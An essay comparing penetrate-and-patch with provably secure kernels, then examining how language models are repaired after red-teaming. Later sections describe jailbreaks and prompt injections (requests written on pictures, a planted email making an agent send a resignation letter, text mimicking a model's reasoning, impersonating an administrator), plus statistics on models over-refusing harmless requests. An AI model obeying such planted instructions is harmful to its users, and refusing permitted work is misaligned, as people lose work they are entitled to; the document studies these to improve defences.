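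The owners of old software are worst off. PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for version 8.1 or anything older, although the October flaws go back to version 5.4. Blanco (2026), in *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte*, cites an internet scan from 28 October that found about 2.65 million servers still reporting version 7.4. Only about 800,000 reported version 8.2, the oldest for which the project had issued a patch. Some of the old servers may still get security fixes, because companies that distribute Linux sometimes add them to old versions themselves. The rest will get no fix for the October flaws or any found later, and attackers may learn another way into them from each new patch for a current version.

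## What the critics proposed instead, and how it fared

The faults of penetrate-and-patch are a reason to give it up only if an alternative does better. The owner of a server stuck on an old version of PHP would be better off with a program that had never needed the fix, and Schell and his colleagues thought they could build something close to that, at least for the part of a computer that protects secrets. The US government spent most of two decades trying to get such systems made and sold, and software companies later adopted a much cheaper version of the idea.

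### How a security kernel works

Some early computers could not be secured by patching. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls the Q-32, a mid-1960s machine on which long jobs had to wait in a slow queue. Users added pointless output to their programs so that the system would treat them as short jobs. When the staff added more queues, users altered the scheduling program. The staff then installed monitoring programs, and users shut those down or replaced them. The staff could not stop them, because the hardware let any program change any other program and the audit records.

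The designer of a security kernel begins by stating the rule the system must enforce. For the military, the obvious rule was "no read up", meaning that nobody may read material above their clearance. This isn't enough on a computer, where programs act for people. Suppose a colonel with a Top Secret clearance uses a text editor that a spy wrote. While he works, the editor copies his file into an unclassified one, which the spy can then read without breaking the rule. Such a program is called a Trojan horse. Checking every program for hidden tricks would be hopeless, so the designers added a second rule, "no write down", which forbids a program that is reading Top Secret material from writing to anything less secret.

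David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the Mitre Corporation, turned these rules into a mathematical model. It has subjects (users and the programs acting for them) and objects (such as files), and each has a level L. A state of the system is a record of which subjects currently have access to which objects. Leaving aside the permissions that users give one another, a state is secure if it meets two conditions:

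- If subject s can read object o, then L(s) ≥ L(o).
- If s can read object o₁ and write to object o₂ at the same time, then L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

They then proved by induction that if a system starts in a secure state, and every operation it allows leads from one secure state to another, it can never reach an insecure state, however many operations an attacker strings together. A kernel with 20 operations allows about ten trillion different sequences of ten, but the person checking it has to examine only the 20 operations. This was Schell's answer to the problem that failed attacks prove little. In 1979 he wrote that such a design would withstand even the attacks its designers had never thought of.

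The programmers now have to build the kernel, the part of the operating system that enforces the model. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), it must control all access to information, protect itself from tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The rest of the operating system has to get access through the kernel. The clinic could do something similar on a small scale by sending every request for a letter through one routine and giving no other code the database password. A demonstration kernel that Mitre built for a small computer had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, compared with 100,000 or more instructions in the operating systems that the Anderson panel had despaired of.

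A small kernel is also easier to guard against planted flaws, because fewer people work on it. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe how the computer maker DEC developed one on a machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network.

Finally, someone has to check that the finished kernel matches the model, which was much harder than the designers had hoped. On one project of the early 1980s, specialists with automated tools verified between two and six lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would need between 7 and 22 years to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines, and DEC's kernel had almost 50,000 statements. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

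The government therefore settled for a proof of the design. Specialists would prove that a detailed specification followed the model, then compare the code with the specification by less formal means. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a well-known theorem prover, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics, replied that a proof of the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the vendor will have changed the product before anyone can finish proving it. Neumann's argument is sensible, but a design proof would have done little about the known holes in Multics. Saltzer had called them all implementation slips, which a design proof leaves to ordinary review and testing. A proof that covered the code of a whole general-purpose kernel came only in 2009, for seL4, which had fewer than 10,000 lines.

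### What the proofs left out

Real systems could not obey the two rules everywhere. A program that manages printers has to read Top Secret files and also send unclassified ones to an ordinary printer, which involves writing down. The designers exempted such programs, which they called trusted subjects, and somebody then had to show that each one deserved that trust. In SCOMP, a secure computer from Honeywell, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had another 10,000.

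Information could also leak without any program breaking the rules against reading up and writing down. Suppose that a Trojan horse with access to Top Secret files and a spy's program with no clearance can both open the same unclassified file. The system reasonably refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. Once a second, the Trojan horse either reads the file to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0. The spy's program tries to write to the file each second and notes whether the system refuses, receiving the secret one bit at a time.

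This is a covert channel, a way of passing information that the security model does not cover. Any shared machine has many of them, and designers found that closing them all made the machine too slow. In Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by people who took part, a Multics developer recalls that their test program passed Top Secret data to an unclassified user at up to 110 baud, which is about ten characters a second, or a typed page every four minutes.

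The model might also be wrong. In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to every request by lowering everyone and everything to the lowest security level. Everybody can then read everything, yet the system still meets both conditions because no level is higher than any other. MacKenzie and Pottinger say people dispute whether this refutes the model. One can reply that no sensible designer would let the levels change like that, but the designer would have to notice the problem independently, because the theorem doesn't rule it out.

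Defenders of patching are therefore right that a proof covers only what is in the model, but how much this matters depends on what is left out. To use a covert channel, a spy must first get a Trojan horse onto the machine and then wait for the data to leak out slowly, whereas on the IBM computer that Schell's tiger team attacked, he could have requested the password file by name.

### The Orange Book's grades

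In August 1983 the Defense Department's new Computer Security Center published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Schell was the centre's deputy director. Vendors would now build secure systems as ordinary products, and the centre would grade them. The government no longer planned to commission its own.

Each grade reflected which security functions a system had and how much reason there was to believe they worked. Lipner lists the systems the drafters had in mind for each class, and his figures for completed evaluations show how far the results fell short of the drafters' hopes.

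| Class | What the vendor had to provide | Example the drafters had in mind | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | Most mature commercial systems | 1 |
| C2 | Also a record of who did what, and no leftover data in reused storage | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | A modified version of GCOS | 28 |
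| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | Multics, as the Pentagon used it | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | Multics rebuilt around a kernel | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, with approved software tools, that the design fits the model | SCOMP and other kernel projects | 4 |

Below these was class D, for systems with minimal protection. The GCOS example is a little surprising, since that system was probably related to the one evaluators had declared "insecurable" in the 1970s. But the centre's staff thought of B1 as "training wheels" for vendors who would soon move on to something better. They expected the interesting work to be in B2 and above, which made up 15 of the 76 evaluations. Several of these were repeat evaluations of the same product.

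### Why the top class sold so badly

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, and never broke even on it. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating, and the company did no more formal proofs.

Delay added to the problems with DEC's kernel. The company conceived it in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but full field tests began only in late 1989. By then, customers were moving from shared computers to individual workstations, and the kernel ran on slow, expensive hardware. To save time, DEC had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers. The field tests went very well, but DEC cancelled the product in 1990, partly because export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies.

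MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Buyers chose something cheaper and newer, and with so few sales the cost of each secure system rose further. Government agencies did the same, asking for strong security when they invited bids and then waiving the requirement.

Many customers also had no use for what the higher classes offered. Banks cared more about people altering records than about people reading them, and had no system of clearances. Even military users found secrecy labels awkward. Schaefer recalls that the Adept-50 gave a new file the highest secrecy level of anything its author had opened during the session, and only people with access to all those files could open it. As a result, users often made files that nobody else could read. Lipner cites a later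 Navy experiment in which a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model was almost unusable.

Evaluation created new problems. The drafters of the Orange Book knew what they meant by its terms from years of shared experience, but the evaluators had only the text. IBM's add-on RACF was one of the drafters' examples of a C2 product, but the evaluators gave it a C1. Evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower classes, so vendors hired people to write them, while the programmers worked without them. Earl Boebert, who had helped sell Multics to the Air Force, adds in Van Vleck's history that evaluators read the criteria more strictly as attackers improved, so a vendor who came two years later had to do more for the same grade.

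In 1999 an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book. In his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson objects that under such schemes the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, and so has a reason to pick a lenient one. According to Lipner, evaluated products turned out to resist attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit to security did not justify the cost.

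That is a poor result for a method meant to replace penetrate-and-patch, but it mostly concerns the lower grades. Most evaluated products had a C2 or B1 rating, neither of which required any proofs, so their record is little evidence about kernels. A1 systems were too few, and had too few users, for anyone to compare their record with that of ordinary products.

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book seems to have done more harm than good. He had sat on the Anderson panel, and as a manager at DEC he decided to cancel the company's kernel. He therefore has some interest in believing that the market was hopeless, but he had also believed in kernels and tried to sell one.

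### Whether Multics ever needed another patch

Supporters of the Orange Book claim that one real product, Multics, never needed a security patch after its evaluation. In Cryptosmith's *Multics was flawless?*, the security engineer Richard Smith reports hearing this from audience members at a conference panel in December 2013. Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013) adds that Schell was in the audience and argued that a system with a high rating should never need a security patch. Two former employees of the National Security Agency said the agency had run a Multics machine for several years without patching it.

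Smith didn't believe this, but his evidence is weak. He had used a Multics system at Honeywell that received occasional updates, but those updates may not have fixed security flaws, and he concedes that most of his experience came before the evaluation. He also mentions that the NSA added a security feature to its machine before using it, but that wasn't a patch. Smith reports secondhand that BLACKER, an A1-rated network security system that Schell also cited, was not considered safe to deploy even though it had passed its evaluation.

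Van Vleck's history contains better evidence for and against the claim. Gary Dixon, who reviewed security changes to Multics for about two years after the evaluation, recalls no significant problems in later releases, though he leaves open whether colleagues had found some before he took over. His account at least roughly supports the claim.

But the evaluation had included a good deal of penetrating and patching. Olin Sibert, a consultant who knew Multics well, joined the team that attacked it in 1984, confident they would find nothing serious. After the first day's discussion he wrote an attack on a flaw in the core of the system, and the next day he showed his colleagues that it worked. The team went on to find five flaws that would each have let a user take over the machine.

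The official report lists 70 confirmed flaws, three quarters of which nobody could exploit. That leaves about 17, which fits Sibert's memory of five critical flaws and about a dozen minor ones. Many of the flaws resembled the moving counter of 1974, in that the system checked something and then used it after it might have changed. MIT researchers had searched for such flaws in 1973 and found at least eight that an attacker could exploit, but a new team still found others eleven years later.

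Honeywell corrected all the flaws that mattered. Sibert does not recall the team attacking Multics again after the repairs, and he says that the evaluators relied on Honeywell's promises of further testing and documentation, and that Honeywell never kept those promises. The evaluation also left out the software that connected Multics to networks. Honeywell cancelled Multics in 1986, so fewer and fewer people had a reason to attack it.

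Several years without a patch do not show that Multics was secure, according to the rule Schell himself had taught the Air Force. The evaluators gave a better reason for confidence when they reported that all the flaws they found were simple mistakes in implementing a sound design. They could tell these mistakes from deeper problems because they had a design to compare the program with.

Smith also argues that owners of unpatched systems protect them with locked rooms and strict procedures, and that this is another form of patching. That definition is too broad, because the designers of Multics had always assumed a locked room and trustworthy operators. But Smith is right that a system's surroundings change; a proof that assumes a locked room doesn't help once the machine is on the internet.

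### Karger and Schell, thirty years later

In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell looked back at their attack on Multics and concluded that security had got worse since. They wrote that Multics had been considerably more secure than most systems on sale in 2002. It had suffered hardly any buffer overflows, for example, thanks to its programming language and hardware. It was also smaller. The core of Multics took up 628 kilobytes in 1973, while a set of security additions to Linux took up, by a rough estimate, 1,767 kilobytes, not counting Linux itself.

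Karger and Schell saw four possible explanations for why people accepted weaker systems in more dangerous surroundings. The systems might be more secure than they seemed, the attackers might be less capable, the information might be less valuable, or people might be unwilling or unable to see that they needed something better. Karger and Schell clearly favoured the last explanation, but the third is reasonable for many users. Someone who would lose a few hundred dollars in a break-in has no reason to pay for a system that can resist an intelligence service.

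Vendors told the critics that customers would not pay for high assurance, and customers said that nobody had ever offered it to them in a mainstream product. SCOMP's sales suggest that the vendors were at least partly right, though SCOMP was hardly mainstream. Nobody has tested whether customers would pay modestly more for a popular, up-to-date system with high assurance, because no vendor has managed to make one.

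Karger and Schell also found it unthinkable that another thirty years would pass without either horrific disasters or the delivery of better technology. Twenty-four years later, the most popular desktop operating systems still don't rest on a proved kernel, and society still gets most of the benefit of its computers, though at a growing cost in repairs.

### Building security in without a proof

Commercial critics of penetrate-and-patch asked for much less than a proof. In *Testing for security during development: why we should scrap penetrate-and-patch*, McGraw (1997, republished in a journal in 1998) complained that companies waited until a system was in use, had a tiger team attack it, and patched whatever the team found. He wanted programmers to borrow methods from the makers of safety-critical software, such as fault injection, in which a tester corrupts a program's data while it runs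 and watches for dangerous behavior.

This is still testing, though it happens earlier, when repairs are cheaper, and the tester can see inside the program. A clean result, like a tiger team's failure to break in, does not show that the program has no flaws. McGraw also started from what he called a "generally held belief" that errors in development cause a large share of security failures. The belief is plausible, and the flaws in Multics fit it, but he did not measure the share.

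His later position was milder. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006), he described standard penetration tests of software as a gauge that runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A program that fails a canned test is in very bad shape, but one that passes may still be in bad shape. He thought such tests worked better on networks, where testers can check for a known correct set-up. He hoped everyone would buy a "badness-ometer" and be shocked into designing software properly. His claim that a program's owner learns nothing from a pass goes slightly too far, as did the Anderson panel's conclusion about failed attacks.

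Neumann, who had by then worked on several attempts to build provably secure systems, was harsher. In a 2010 message to the Secure Coding mailing list, he wrote that penetration testing and automatic code scanning were both looking at "the WRONG END of the horse" after it had left the barn.

The best-known attack on the method is Marcus Ranum's 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, which lists penetrate-and-patch third. Ranum argued that if the method worked, people would have run out of flaws to find in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, yet they had been finding two or three a month for years. But Microsoft kept adding code to the browser, and flaws in the new code could have kept the rate steady even if the method was working.

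Ranum's examples of the alternative were a better argument. He praised the mail programs Postfix and Qmail, which consisted of separate parts with few privileges each and had very few known bugs. The kernel's central idea, limiting how much code has to be right, had worked in widely used free software without a formal proof or a five-year wait for a grade.

### Microsoft after 2002

Microsoft tried the same approach on a far larger scale. In January 2002, after a series of damaging internet worms, Bill Gates told the company's staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. Microsoft halted most work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and reviewed old code. It then turned these measures into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Under this process, a team designing a product works out how someone might attack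 it, uses tools to catch dangerous code, and has a final security review before release. Steven Lipner, who had managed DEC's kernel, created the process and led it for years.

Microsoft reported that Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through much of this, had well under half as many serious security bulletins as Windows 2000 over a comparable period. The count is Microsoft's own and covers only flaws that somebody had found. Better code may not explain all of the improvement, because Microsoft also began to ship Windows with many features switched off. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a programmer's comment on Ranum's list, singled out this policy as "really working". A flaw in a switched-off feature remains in the program, but an attacker usually can't reach it.

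The new process did not end the need for patches. In October 2003 Microsoft began to release them on a fixed day each month, and in 2026 a single monthly update could contain hundreds of fixes. Microsoft had promised only to reduce the number and severity of flaws, and by its own figures it did so for a time.

An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, defends patching on the usual grounds that people use most software for many years in conditions its designers could not foresee, so even careful work will need correcting. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, asked in 2014 how patching could be better than proper design and testing when a vendor had stopped issuing fixes. The two points are compatible, because good design reduces the number of patches a product needs, which matters most to people who have to keep using it after the patches stop.

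### What mature practice kept

The makers of Multics had combined the two approaches by the mid-1980s. According to Van Vleck's contributors, any change to the security software after the evaluation had to pass the normal review and tests. Specially trained people then audited the change, and further tests checked that it had not broken any security function. The changed software ran on the developers' machines and at MIT before any other customer received it. This made changes more expensive, but Dixon remembers the extra audits finding only a few minor problems.

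Large software companies now do much of this far more quickly, with automatic tools. They have learned from the critics to consider attacks during design and to confine risky code so that a mistake in it does less harm, as Mozilla does with Firefox's sandbox. They also still release patches and hire people to attack the finished software. Even Karger and Schell, one of whom was working for IBM's team of ethical hackers at the time, noted that penetration tests find some flaws worth repairing, though they called testing useless against a well-hidden trap door.

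Most companies have not adopted the mathematical proof, or the rule that a system without one should not hold anything really valuable. They rely on their reviewers' judgement and on quickly repairing what the reviewers miss. The clinic could do the same at a modest cost by having its one routine for fetching letters reviewed and then paying a tester to attack it. If the tester got in, the programmer could compare the written rule with a small piece of code and find out which was wrong.

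## How language models are fixed after red-teaming

When developers find a language model answering a forbidden request, they train it further, add a filter, or change its instructions, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. These are behaviour-level fixes, which correct what a model does on known bad inputs without developers having verified the cause.

### One round

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team tested a model that reads both pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with something illegal when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote it across a picture.

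The team records each attack in a standard form that lists the system, the kind of person the testers were imitating, their techniques, the weakness that let the attack work, and the harm that could follow. In this case, the team listed the weakness as "insufficient VLM safety training", where VLM means vision language model. For the clinic, the form would have said that the program does not compare the name on the letter with the name on the account, and a programmer could have started work from that. The entry for the model gives a remedy, more safety training, without explaining why the model treats words in a picture differently.

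Microsoft's red team finds failures but leaves the product's developers to fix them. The developers usually can't fix everything at once, so someone has to decide which failures to fix first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what widely available tools allow, how many harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily people can find out about it. A jailbreak that takes fifty tries and produces only what a weaker model would have given can be fixed later.

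The developers then turn the failures into training examples. For the picture attack, they might make several hundred pictures with forbidden requests written on them and pair each with a refusal. They would also want pictures of recipes and road signs paired with helpful answers, since otherwise the model might learn to refuse any picture that contains words. People or another model can write the examples.

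Training on these examples usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make the good reply more likely, word by word, much as in pretraining. In direct preference optimization, they supply a good and a bad reply to the same request and adjust the weights to increase the probability of the good one relative to the bad one.

Finally, the developers test the new version on the old failures as well as the new ones. Anthropic's published tests from June 2026 cover single requests, harmful and harmless, as well as longer conversations and prompt injection. Repeating the old tests matters because later training can undo earlier training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that adapting a model to a special task can remove its safety training even when the new examples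 contain nothing harmful. They also found that safety scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the set-up, so a small improvement from one round to the next may be noise. If the results are good enough, the company releases the model; otherwise, the developers repeat the process.

### Why nobody can point to the flaw

The smallest of Microsoft's Phi-3 models consists of 3.8 billion numbers, and a training example can change many of them slightly. Anyone with copies of the model from before and after a round of training could list every change by subtracting one from the other. But the list might have billions of entries, and none would be labelled with the behaviour it affected, such as refusing requests written on pictures. By contrast, a competent programmer could read the typical software fix in Li and Paxson's collection in a minute.

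Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out what happens inside language models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They add that methods for explaining models have lagged behind what the models can do. Developers may one day be able to check a repair by examining the mechanism behind it, but for now they mostly judge it by running more tests.

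A model uses the same parameters to answer every request, so training it on one request also changes its answers to others. Developers depend on this to make a few hundred examples cover thousands of rewordings. But nobody decides how far the effect spreads. It may spread too little, so the model refuses forbidden requests about photographs but not about cartoons, or too far, so the model refuses to read out a road sign.

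### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft prepared three small language models for release using what it called a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled training examples, trained several candidate versions, and ran standard safety tests to choose which to send to the company's red team. The red team worked independently of the developers, and its findings determined what went into the next set of examples.

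The red team imitated two kinds of user. The unskilled user asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or in a conversation of five or eight turns that GPT-4 conducted automatically. The more capable user disguised requests in simple codes, used publicly available jailbreaks, or began with innocent questions and gradually escalated. The requests covered phishing and cybersecurity, current events, bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. Software generated many of the prompts and scored the replies, and the testers checked the scores by hand.

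Haider and colleagues ran the models on prompts the red team had used and found that, after several rounds, they produced 75% less harmful content on average. This is a large improvement, but the comparison is between models with and without safety training, and the paper doesn't say how many rounds there were, so we can't tell how much the later rounds added to the first. Haider and colleagues write that a single round would not have been enough, which is plausible, but they give no scores for one. The red team's findings had also guided the training, so the prompts tested how well the training dealt with problems already known.

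Another of their tests found a smaller improvement. When an AI agent tried to jailbreak the models in simulated conversations, the finished Phi-3 models gave answers that were at least slightly harmful 11% to 12% of the time, compared with 15% for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model that refused hardly anything. The comparison is loose, because Phi-2 is a different model and the test counts even very mild harm. Still, it suggests that the improvement depended a good deal on the type of attack.

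Microsoft released an updated series, Phi-3.5, in August 2024. Fluent speakers tested its largest model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. In all four languages, it resisted well-known jailbreaks but produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech when the testers drew it into playing a role over several turns. Haider and colleagues conclude that the models have the "same fundamental limitations" as any other modern language model.

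Phi-4, the next model, went through the loop too. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team spent two weeks on it and identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of training. The report calls for more red-teaming across a wider range of harms. After more than 80 red-teaming operations, Bullwinkel and colleagues list as a lesson that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Landwehr and colleagues had called penetrate-and-patch "unending" thirty years earlier, but as a reason to look for another method.

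### Filters and quick fixes

Retraining a large model takes time and can disrupt behavior that already worked. Developers can instead add a filter, which leaves the model unchanged. The filter is usually a smaller model, called a classifier, which reads the user's request or the main model's reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. Developers can also change the standing instructions the model receives with each request, for example by telling it to treat text on web pages as information and never as orders.

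Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well such fixes work when a company has seen only a few examples of a new attack. They begin from the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, and suggest that companies watch for new ones and block them quickly. They compared five fixes:

- a list of text patterns to block, written and refined by a language model;
- further training of a filter on examples of the attack;
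- a simple statistical classifier that compares the request's meaning with known attacks;
- a filter that receives the five most similar known attacks as examples each time it reads a request;
- an extra instruction added to the end of the user's message.

For all five fixes, Peng and colleagues first gave a language model one successful jailbreak, asked it to summarise the trick, and had it write up to a thousand imitations that made other harmful requests. They then used both the imitations and the original to develop each fix.

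Retraining the filter worked best. With one observed example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. For jailbreaks that hide the request in a code, the filter had seen requests with each letter shifted along the alphabet or replaced by a number, and then had to recognise Morse. Without the imitations, about 12% of all the attacks still got through the retrained filter, compared with 1.3% with the full thousand.

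This goes further than the clinic's repairs, which blocked one route at a time. But Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep probing the new filter. Their approach also works only if the company notices the first successful attack, and they warn that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do substantial damage.

### A repair to Claude Fable 5

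Anthropic had to make a quick fix under unusual pressure in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a powerful model with filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it that got past the filters, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

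Anthropic says it found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. On its proposed scale, the jailbreak would therefore have scored low for how much it helped an attacker. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. But the new filter also interrupted more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

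A figure like 99% applies to only one technique. It is like the result the clinic's tester gets when she tries letter 1042 again and can't open it, but the clinic's programmer could also show her the new line of code, which a language model's developer can't do.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests, is the best-known side effect of these fixes. A model trained not to help with murder may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Haider and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that an overcautious model is likely to refuse and 200 harmful prompts.

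| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |

Haider and colleagues see a trade-off, since models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The results in their table fit this pattern only roughly. Llama 3, a model from Meta, refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones. Haider and colleagues describe Llama 3 as slightly better, which seems to understate the difference. Some of the refusals of harmless prompts were evidently due to how Microsoft trained its models and were not an unavoidable result of making them safe.

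Even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches it but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. It calls this the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5.

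Fable 5's filters at first blocked nearly all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company narrowed the filters in August. It consulted outside experts and rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, describing harmless cases in more detail. It then retrained the filter on new examples made from those rules. Afterward, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful material, but gives no figure for how much it misses, so readers cannot check that claim.

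These refusals came mainly from the filters. Anthropic reported at launch that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests in ordinary areas such as user wellbeing. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model, but calls the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating. A switch in up to one session in twenty is a lot for someone who writes software all day. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that a further update would cut cybersecurity interruptions by roughly 60% for some users. It also quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

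Over-refusal is more like an outage after a bad patch than Honeywell's faulty repair of Multics, because it gives attackers no new way in. But it gives the company a commercial reason to loosen the fix.

### Attackers that learn

So far, the loop of attacking and patching has run only as fast as people could find attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, complain that defenders are always behind because they patch a fixed model only after attackers have found its flaws. They propose training an attacker and a defender together, so that each has to adapt to the other.

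By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using an automated attacker to test its web-browsing assistant. The company's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack, in which the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the assistant against such attacks and released it to all users. It also used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the assistant's instructions.

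OpenAI defends the method as a "familiar lesson from security", which is to keep testing real systems, react to failures and ship fixes. Schell drew nearly the opposite lesson. But OpenAI also writes that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Schell's main objection doesn't apply, because OpenAI isn't inferring that the system is secure.

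Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks by people are too small to train on, because a model soon learns to resist the patterns in the collection but stays vulnerable to others. Their attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against a range of defending models. Each game starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web for a document. The attacker is given a goal, such as stealing a password, and may alter one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The defender then carries on with its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works and obeys the rules of the game, and the defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes the task. After each game, training makes both models more likely to repeat whatever earned a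 reward.

In a smaller experiment with the same method, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a trick and rose again when the attacker found another. This is an automated form of penetrate-and-patch, and a single training run can contain a great many rounds. OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this type. The search for attacks also becomes broader, because Wallace and colleagues can hide attacks in the tasks they already use for training, including in emails, calendars, web pages and code.

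Earlier automated attackers had been less useful. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that they tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained an attacker against one defender, and they largely fixed it by adding defenders with different weaknesses. One of the more inventive resulting attacks was a web page containing text that imitated the defending model's private reasoning. The model treated the text as its own reasoning and followed the instructions in it. In one test, an older model, GPT-5.1, resisted only about 5% of such attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted about 96%.

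GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. In a copy of a 2025 competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

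The rewards also discourage over-refusal, because a defender that ignores everything it reads will resist the attack but fail the task. OpenAI reports, based on tests it designed, that GPT-5.6's safety gains did not come from refusing more.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with pictures, long conversations and requests for forbidden information, and that robustness "remains far from solved". People must still decide what the attacker should try to achieve and what counts as success. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this point about standard safety tests, which can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. In one of their own operations, they asked whether a persuasive model could run telephone scams by itself. They jailbroke a model, connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, and showed that such a system was feasible. An automated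 attacker could have helped with the jailbreak, but only after somebody had thought of the scam.

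## Whether fixes to a language model hold against new attacks

A fix can block every attack that developers have collected and still fail against an attack designed with the fix in mind. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, models that name what is in a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers proposed one defence after another, tested each against the standard attack programs, and reported that the attacks mostly failed.

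### What image classifiers taught testers

Most of those programs relied on the gradient, which measures how the classifier's answer would change if each part of the picture changed slightly. Some defences, such as adding random noise, spoiled this calculation, so the programs failed to find pictures that fooled the classifier even though such pictures still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got past seven of them with attacks designed for this kind of defence.

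An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The paper concluded that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Schell had told the Air Force much the same about tiger teams.

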